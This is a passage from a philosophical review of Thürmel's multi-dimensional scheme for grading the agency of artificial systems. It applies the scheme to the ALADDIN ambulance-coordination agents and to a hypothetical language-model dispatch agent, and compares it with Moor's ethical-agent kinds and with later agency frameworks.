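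Montali and Plebani (2017) have since proposed writing mutual promises and obligations, with their deadlines, into business processes so that smart devices can handle them directly. A device could then register that a delivery is late, but the obligation presumably still belongs to the company that promised the delivery. Thürmel left open whether such synthetic norms count as obligations outside a virtual environment.

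In 2015 Thürmel suggested that household robots might provide the "first tentative examples" of shared cooperative activity. She added that mixed teams in factories and health care show "modest sociality", Bratman's term for acting together in small groups where no member has authority over another. A hospital that gives orders to its software hardly meets that condition.

### The ALADDIN ambulances

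Thürmel's favourite example, the ALADDIN disaster-response project, is a good test because its designers stated each participant's goals. *Agent-Based Coordination Technologies in Disaster Management* (Ramchurn, Rogers and colleagues, 2008) describes a demonstrator in which the bidders are ambulance trusts, which run ambulance services in districts such as Surrey and Hampshire. Each trust pays for its own vehicles and acts selfishly, trying to keep its costs down and its profits up. In one version, a central auctioneer gives each free ambulance to the trust that pays most and takes it back after the rescue. In the other, the trusts start with their own ambulances and sell the spare ones to each other.

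The trusts are responsive to one another, since a trust with many casualties can bid for vehicles that its neighbours don't need. But they fail the other two conditions, so their interaction is much closer to the crowded pavement than to the trip to Boston. Each trust's goal is to rescue the people in its own district, and only the designers want the best result for everybody. A trust will sell an ambulance to a neighbour in trouble at the right price, but it has no reason to give one away.

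In a second demonstration, a single trust divides its ambulances into teams, so there is no conflict of interest. The calculation is hard because ten ambulances can form 1,023 teams, and there are 115,975 ways of dividing all ten into teams. The program rates a team by its travel time, the work it can do and the work that the rescue requires. The ambulances all serve one goal, but they do not commit themselves to it, because the algorithm assigns them. The arrangement therefore resembles a single agent. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) had already required more of a team of programs. Its members had to keep track of the group's effort as a whole and care how it was going.

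ALADDIN's agents score fairly high on Thürmel's scales. Adams, Field and colleagues describe in *The ALADDIN Project* agents that predict events, plan accordingly and communicate directly with their peers. One listed learning method is fictitious play, in which an agent counts its partners' past moves and expects the same frequencies in future, clearly attributing a disposition to them. An agent with all these features that communicates by auction would have the tuple (4, 2, 3, 1), in the order activity, adaptivity, interaction, personification, and would have the same tuple if it worked selflessly for the whole region. The four scales measure what an entity can do, but Bratman's conditions also depend on its commitments, so no tuple can show that a team meets them.

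Some of the same researchers later studied teams that included people. In *Agile planning for real-world disaster response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) considered a program that assigns tasks to human responders, who may refuse them for reasons it doesn't know. They found that making a new plan after each refusal was inefficient. In trials reported in *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016), human commanders could request plans from a planning agent. The commanders took on a more supervisory role, and more tasks were completed, more efficiently, than when people divided up the work without the agent. In this arrangement, the commander and the planner respond to each other. The commitment is still mostly on the human side, since the commander can decide to rescue the operation from a bad plan, while the planner only calculates another one.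 Thürmel's suggestion that such teams approach shared cooperative activity is fair if "approach" means meeting the first condition and part of the second.

In Thürmel's terms, most of ALADDIN's rescues had only virtual actuality. According to the University of Southampton's *Intelligent Systems for Disaster Management*, the project's tools had so far been used to evaluate and demonstrate algorithms, and the researchers hoped to adapt them for Hampshire's emergency planners.

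### A language-model agent in 2026

A language-model agent is a program that combines a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) with tools for searching, running code and sending messages. Suppose the dispatch centre uses one in 2026. It reads the crews' messages, messages one crew to check whether a road is passable, and drafts a new plan if the answer is no.

| Entity type | Activity | Adaptivity | Interaction | Personification |
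|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ALADDIN auction agent | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Language-model agent | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Adult human | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The agent anticipates and replans, so it is proactive. It also sets its own intermediate goals, but it stays below the top step for activity because the dispatch centre assigned the rescue.

It gets the maximum for interaction. Such agents now exchange unscripted messages with people and with each other, so Thürmel's 2015 remark that "ad hoc communications often remain a technical challenge" no longer holds. The harder problem now is turning those exchanges into good teamwork. *PARLEY* (2026), for example, tests how language models collaborate on puzzles that give the partners unequal positions.

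Personification is the most debatable score. Suppose a crew last saw the bridge before the flood and has heard nothing since. If the agent warns the crew without being asked, it is taking the crew's false belief about the bridge into account. Current models can reason this way, which is enough for a 4 because Thürmel treats personification as a practical matter of attribution. But the agent may not give the warning every time. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) treats attributing mental states as an ability for agents to learn by cooperating repeatedly. This is sensible because answering a question about somebody's beliefs is easier than acting on the answer at the right moment.

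Nobody wrote a model of other minds into the network for an engineer to read, so the score also has to come from watching what the agent does. Thürmel finds that method insufficient for machines.

Thürmel's statement that personification is "non-existent in most material and software agents" may still be true, since most software resembles a heating control more than a dispatcher, but it no longer describes what software can do. Her remark that an agent's commitment to its goal is usually "hard-wired" is also out of date, because people give a language-model agent its goal in ordinary words and can change it halfway through the job.

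*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, applies Bratman's conditions to such agents and finds only a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. It argues that current systems form no intentions about what "we" will do, have no normative commitments and can't share in common knowledge. It supports this with a 2004 paper by Floridi and Sanders, which is too old to show what the systems of 2026 lack. Bratman also presents his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary, and allows that other mechanisms might produce the same result. A better test is whether the agent fits its plan to the crew's, keeps going as long as they do and takes over when they are stuck. It can do all of this if instructed to. But a new instruction can also end its support in the middle of a rescue, even if nothing about the rescue has changed, whereas Bratman expects intentions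 to be more stable.

### Acting with fixed weights

The adaptivity score of 2 needs justification because a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, ordinarily stay fixed in use. It is therefore unclear whether the agent meets Thürmel's condition for acting rather than behaving.

Training covers the part of the condition that concerns development. The agent can also adapt during a session because it responds to everything in its context, the text the model is given as input. If a crew reports that the map shows a road that isn't there, the agent can avoid that road for the rest of the session. Clearing the context erases the correction unless the agent saved a note that it will read next time.

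One could object that this isn't learning, because the network computes the same function throughout. But the same is true of programs that everyone agrees can learn. Suppose a bid agent has a strategy s and revises it after each auction x by a fixed rule g:

s(t+1) = g(s(t), x(t))

Since g never changes, the strategy at any time depends only on the first strategy and the auctions so far. The agent's bids are therefore a fixed function of its history. Likewise, apart from any random choice of words, the output of a language model with fixed weights w and a history h in its context is a fixed function f(w, h). In both cases the rule stays the same and the stored information changes. The two differ in how much they can store and for how long, which is important, but a person who can no longer form lasting memories still acts.

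Thürmel's definition of adaptivity requires changes in observable characteristics but doesn't specify where an entity must store them. The running agent, with its context and notes, therefore meets her condition, while a file of weights on a disk does not, because it does nothing. A model that answers single questions and starts afresh each time is a borderline case, similar to the bid agent whose owner has switched off its learning. The classification depends on whether the chosen level of abstraction includes the context and notes. For the dispatch centre it should include them, because the crews deal with the whole running system.

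## How far the scheme can be trusted, and how it was received

Thürmel prefers levels of abstraction to Rammert's practical fiction mainly because engineers built the machines and can examine how they work. In her 2015 chapter, she writes that someone who knows the conceptual model behind a program can make "educated guesses" about its future behaviour. Even such guesses would let a designer rate a machine on the scheme's scales before it is first switched on.

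### Emergent behaviour

A person who knows a program's design doesn't necessarily know what the program can do, even if the design determines everything it can do. Thürmel's own work on emergence shows why. In *Emergence and Chance in Agent-based Simulations*, Thürmel adopts V. Darley's 1994 definition of a true emergent phenomenon as "one for which the optimal means of prediction is simulation".

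Suppose every ambulance program raises its next bid slightly after losing an auction. The rule looks sensible, but during a flood, forty such programs may all bid for jobs in one crowded district and leave another without ambulances. Nobody wrote that pattern into the code, and an engineer who has read every line would probably discover it only by running the system.

Philosophers call such a pattern weakly emergent. It reduces in principle to the moves of its parts, but the calculation is so complex that it can only be done by simulation. Strongly emergent properties would not reduce to the parts at all, and Thürmel notes that many scientists doubt there are any examples apart from consciousness.

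Thürmel mostly welcomes unanticipated events. She regards them as a key feature of multi-agent systems and wants engineers to make creative use of them, for instance when designing new molecules or policies. She concedes that unpredictability makes validating the models "nontrivial". But engineers who count on unanticipated events can't expect the specification to list everything the system will do. They have to run the system and watch, which is close to the method Thürmel finds insufficient when sociologists use it.

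As a partial remedy, she suggests pairing the agent-based model with equations that describe the system as a whole. Equations for the flow of vehicles between districts might reveal the shortage before any simulated flood, but they would help only with quantities that somebody had thought to include.

### Trained networks

*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin 2020) divides artificial systems into those that follow rules their developers wrote, those that learn their own way of solving a task, and hybrids of the two. Neural networks belong to the second group. Engineers choose a network's structure, training data and the score that training is meant to improve, and training then sets the weights. An engineer can look up every weight and still not know whether the network can predict a rival's bid.

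Researchers in interpretability try to close this gap by working out what a network's internal activity means. Their methods explain some of this activity, but they do not yet describe a network as completely as a written specification describes a rule-based program. Developers therefore know less about these networks than Thürmel's method requires.

Longin's paper contains an example of how a judgement from design can fail. Longin asked whether machines could have a minimal theory of mind, the ability to track what others have encountered and what their goals are without a full concept of belief. Longin argued that learning systems only extrapolate patterns from data, so engineers would have to design a system specifically to attribute goals to what it observes. Language models have since learned from text to reason about people's goals and false beliefs, though no one built a component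 for that purpose.

### What a designer can still know

Thürmel has a good reply, although she doesn't put it this way herself. A specification often shows the highest point a machine could reach on a scale, even if it may not show how high the machine will actually get. A program without an outgoing channel can't send messages, and one that stores nothing between auctions can't learn from past ones. These limits apply to trained networks too. Tests can show what a machine is able to do within the limits, because a machine that has anticipated a rival's bid is evidently able to do so.

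A designer could therefore record each score as a range. Let f be the highest step the machine has reached in tests and c the highest step its construction allows. Its real maximum m then satisfies

f ≤ m ≤ c

For a heating control with a fixed rule, f and c are both 2 on the activity scale, so its activity level is known. A bid agent built around a trained network is harder to place. Suppose that in tests it has chosen between bids and learned from past auctions, which gives it at least 3 for activity and 2 for adaptivity. The code around the network fixes the agent's goal, so the agent can't reach the top step on either scale. But the network may have learned to predict rivals' bids, which would raise the agent's activity to 4.

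The bid agent's tuple is thus either (3, 2) or (4, 2). The traffic control system from the earlier example, at (4, 1), ranks below (4, 2) but is unranked against (3, 2). The bid agent therefore outranks the traffic control system only if the bid agent's tuple is (4, 2), which neither the code nor the tests have established.

For programs with written rules, the ranges are usually narrow, mostly because of the design. For trained networks, the ranges are wide and engineers narrow them mostly by testing, so Thürmel's objection to classifying by observation is much weaker there. Her approach still has a practical advantage, because an engineer can run the same system a thousand times and change one condition at a time, while a sociologist at a real rescue sees it happen only once.

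The limits also depend on where the designer draws the system's boundary. A language model can have a memory if its saved notes count as part of the system, and an ant colony can learn things that its individual ants cannot. Test results may not carry over to the place where the system will work, because the testbed may differ from it. Thürmel thinks they often do carry over when the participants reason only about means to a goal, as in a smart energy grid. She advises "great care" where people are involved, because software agents do not share human drives and have at best synthesised emotions.

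The scheme's other weakness is that its steps are loosely defined. Thürmel placed bid agents differently in different texts. Better knowledge of machines would not fix this, because users cannot learn from testing a machine which definition of "proactive" to apply.

### Consciousness and moral status

Thürmel's scales cannot show whether a machine is conscious, even if every score is correct. They measure what an entity does with information, including information about other minds, but not whether it experiences anything. In her workshop paper, Thürmel accepts the philosopher James Moor's 2006 statement that technical agents "lack humans' consciousness, intentionality and free will", though she does not derive it from her scales. She quotes Moor to make the point that a program could lack all three and still have some autonomy in a working relationship.

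The scheme cannot settle moral status either. A newborn baby would score low on activity, interaction and personification, well below the language-model agent at the dispatch centre, yet few people would conclude that the agent's interests matter more than the baby's. Thürmel could answer that the baby, like the sleeping dispatcher, belongs to the type "human being", which has a high maximum. But nothing in the scheme favours that type over "newborn", so a person who picks the broader type to protect the baby has already decided that the baby matters.

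### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

For ethics, Thürmel borrows a separate classification from Moor, who sorted agents by how ethical considerations enter into what they do.

| Moor's kind | Condition | Thürmel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | its use has good or bad effects | software agents used as mere tools |
| Implicit ethical agent | its internal functions promote ethical behaviour or avoid unethical behaviour | electronic auctions |
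| Explicit ethical agent | it represents ethics explicitly and acts on that knowledge | disaster-management systems |
| Full ethical agent | it makes ethical judgements generally and can justify them | none so far |

Thürmel qualifies her examples of Moor's middle two kinds, implicit and explicit ethical agents, with an "if", which matters most for disaster management. She cites the ALADDIN project, but the ambulance trusts in its best-known demonstration bid to keep costs down and profits up. If the market helps the injured, it does so because its designers chose good rules, which fits Moor's implicit kind. To be explicit, a program would need something like a stated duty to treat the most urgent cases first, which it could apply even when the market price favoured treating others.

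Thürmel leaves open whether any software will ever be a full ethical agent, but she thinks the first "proto-ethical systems" are already in place. She also adds a negative counterpart to Moor's list, with amoral agents ranging from those that merely have harmful effects to those that explicitly represent bad principles. Game designers might want to use such agents as characters.

An agent's scores on the agency scales do not determine which of Moor's kinds it belongs to. Two auction agents could both have the tuple (4, 2, 3, 1) while only one contained the duty to treat urgent cases first. In the conclusion of the 2015 chapter, Thürmel proposes adapting Moor's work to her framework. She also suggests using the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall's work to add commitments, which would address the tuples' failure to show whether a team's members are committed to it. She does not carry out either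 proposal in that chapter.

### Responsibility

Thürmel writes that people do not currently delegate legal or moral responsibility to technical agents. She is describing the practice of the time, and she points to legal scholars who were already debating alternatives.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose 2011 book Thürmel quotes, held that artificial agents could in principle qualify for legal personality. They expected such agents to obey the law more reliably than people because the agents would be better at recognising and remembering rules. They also thought that even an agent that mechanically weighed gains and losses could take a threat of punishment into account. In 2013, Ugo Pagallo considered legal personhood for robots relevant only in the long term and paid more attention to people who use robots as accomplices.

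The scales do have some bearing on this debate. A threat can only deter something that chooses between alternatives. Punishing a heating control would therefore be pointless, while a bid agent might at least include a fine in its calculations. The scales also help after an accident by showing which participants could have acted differently. If the wrong ambulance went to the collapsed building, it matters whether the program could have chosen another one and whether the dispatcher could have overruled it.

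Responsibility also depends on roles, which a tuple does not record. Two dispatchers may have identical scores even though one was on duty on the night of a failure and the other was on holiday. Emergent behaviour makes responsibility even harder to assign. Pagallo observed that in some fields intelligence comes more from the rules of the game than from individual choices, and the same is true of failures. If forty bidding programs each behave reasonably but together leave a district without ambulances, classifying each program will not locate the fault. An investigator would do better to ask who set the auction rules and whether anyone tested them with forty bidders.

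### The reception of the scheme

Misselhorn (2015) placed Thürmel's chapter in the part on concepts of agency, which opens *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. The chapter next to it, by Anika Fiebich, Nhung Nguyen and Sarah Schwarzkopf, offers a two-dimensional approach to cooperation with robots, so Thürmel was not the only contributor who wanted more than one scale.

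In her introduction, Misselhorn first distinguishes types of agents and their capacities, then asks at what point a group of them starts to act collectively. Thürmel also moves from individuals to groups, but she lists forms of joint activity without specifying when collective action begins. Misselhorn argues that different kinds of collective agency involve agents with different capacities. Thürmel's list needs this kind of link between joint activities and the capacities of the agents involved, but mostly lacks it.

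Misselhorn and Thürmel also understand adaptivity differently. Misselhorn treats it as partly a matter of value, since being able to adjust to its surroundings is good for an agent. Thürmel's definition requires only that an entity's observable characteristics change with its environment. A bid agent that learned to offer more after each lost bid until its ambulance trust ran out of money would still score for adaptivity on Thürmel's scale, though the change seems to do the agent no good.

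There is little evidence that other scholars have taken up the scheme. Thürmel's later chapter on agent-based simulation cites her 2012 paper and her dissertation, but four searches by title and citation found no work by anyone else that uses, criticises or lists the scheme. Other scholars may still have discussed it, because such searches easily miss reference lists in printed books and in German-language research. The publisher's page for Misselhorn's volume shows 79 citations, but that figure covers all fifteen chapters and isn't broken down by chapter. The German Digital Library offers only the table of contents of Thürmel's dissertation online.

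### Parallel schemes

Other writers have graded agency too. Longin, who was also working in Munich, cites another chapter from Misselhorn's volume but not Thürmel's. Longin proposes a single scale that runs from a broad notion of agency, which even a biological cell can satisfy, to Davidson's intentional action. The middle of the scale draws on the minimal theory of mind by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, which Thürmel had cited for the lowest step of personification. Because it is a single scale, Longin's has the drawback that Thürmel found in Rammert's.

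*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) comes closer to Thürmel's scheme, sorting agents by seven criteria. Dodig-Crnkovic had co-edited the 2012 proceedings in which Thürmel first published her scheme, yet the article does not cite it. The reference list gives 2009 as the date of an earlier version, but according to the prologue the work began in 2014. If 2009 is right, the original classification came before Thürmel's and so was not based on it.

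Two recent accounts respond to newer AI systems. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's "agency profile" on five dimensions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions and draw up profiles to show which oversight problems different kinds of agent raise. These profiles are much like Thürmel's value tuples, but resemblance alone is not evidence that she influenced either account, so both count as parallels.

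| Account | What it grades or sorts | What Thürmel's scales lack |
|---|---|---|
| Longin | one scale from broad to narrow agency | a place for Davidson's standard |
| Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin | cognition, mobility, interaction, autonomy, learning, cooperation, type of algorithm | mobility; competing as against collaborating |
| Dung | goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact, long-term planning, acting for reasons | direct impact; acting for reasons |
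| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | efficacy; generality |

Some of these additions would repair faults in Thürmel's scheme. Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin's cooperation criterion separates agents that only compete from those that collaborate, so it could help to distinguish a selfish ambulance trust from one that served the whole region. (Their "interaction" criterion, despite its name, covers what Thürmel calls activity, ranging from inactive through reactive to proactive agents.) In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, an agent's efficacy depends partly on the kind of environment in which it can have effects. Thürmel insists on the difference between a simulated flood and a real one, but her tuple has no entry for it.

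Generality matters more now than it did in 2015. A bidding program did one job, so its designers could describe it with one tuple. A language-model agent may plan well for ambulances but badly for helicopters, and a single activity score would not show the difference.

One advantage of Thürmel's scheme is that it has separate dimensions for how an agent communicates and how it understands its partners, which neither Dung nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include. Most of her account of joint agency depends on these two scales, and they would be most useful for mixed teams of people and machines.

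*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is closer to Thürmel's levels of abstraction than to her scales. It argues that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a frame, which includes choices about where the system ends and which goals to attribute to it. Thürmel likewise lets the designer, the sociologist and the lawyer describe one program through different variables. But she presents this as a choice about description, while Abel and colleagues argue that agency itself depends on the frame. On their view, two observers could disagree about whether the heating control is an agent without either being wrong.

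The heating behaves the same way whoever is watching, so observers who share a frame can check each other's scores. Observers with different frames need a way to translate between them, but Thürmel says only that the levels are related and need not be identical. Until someone supplies that translation, it is not safe to compare the designer's tuple for the bidding program with the lawyer's.
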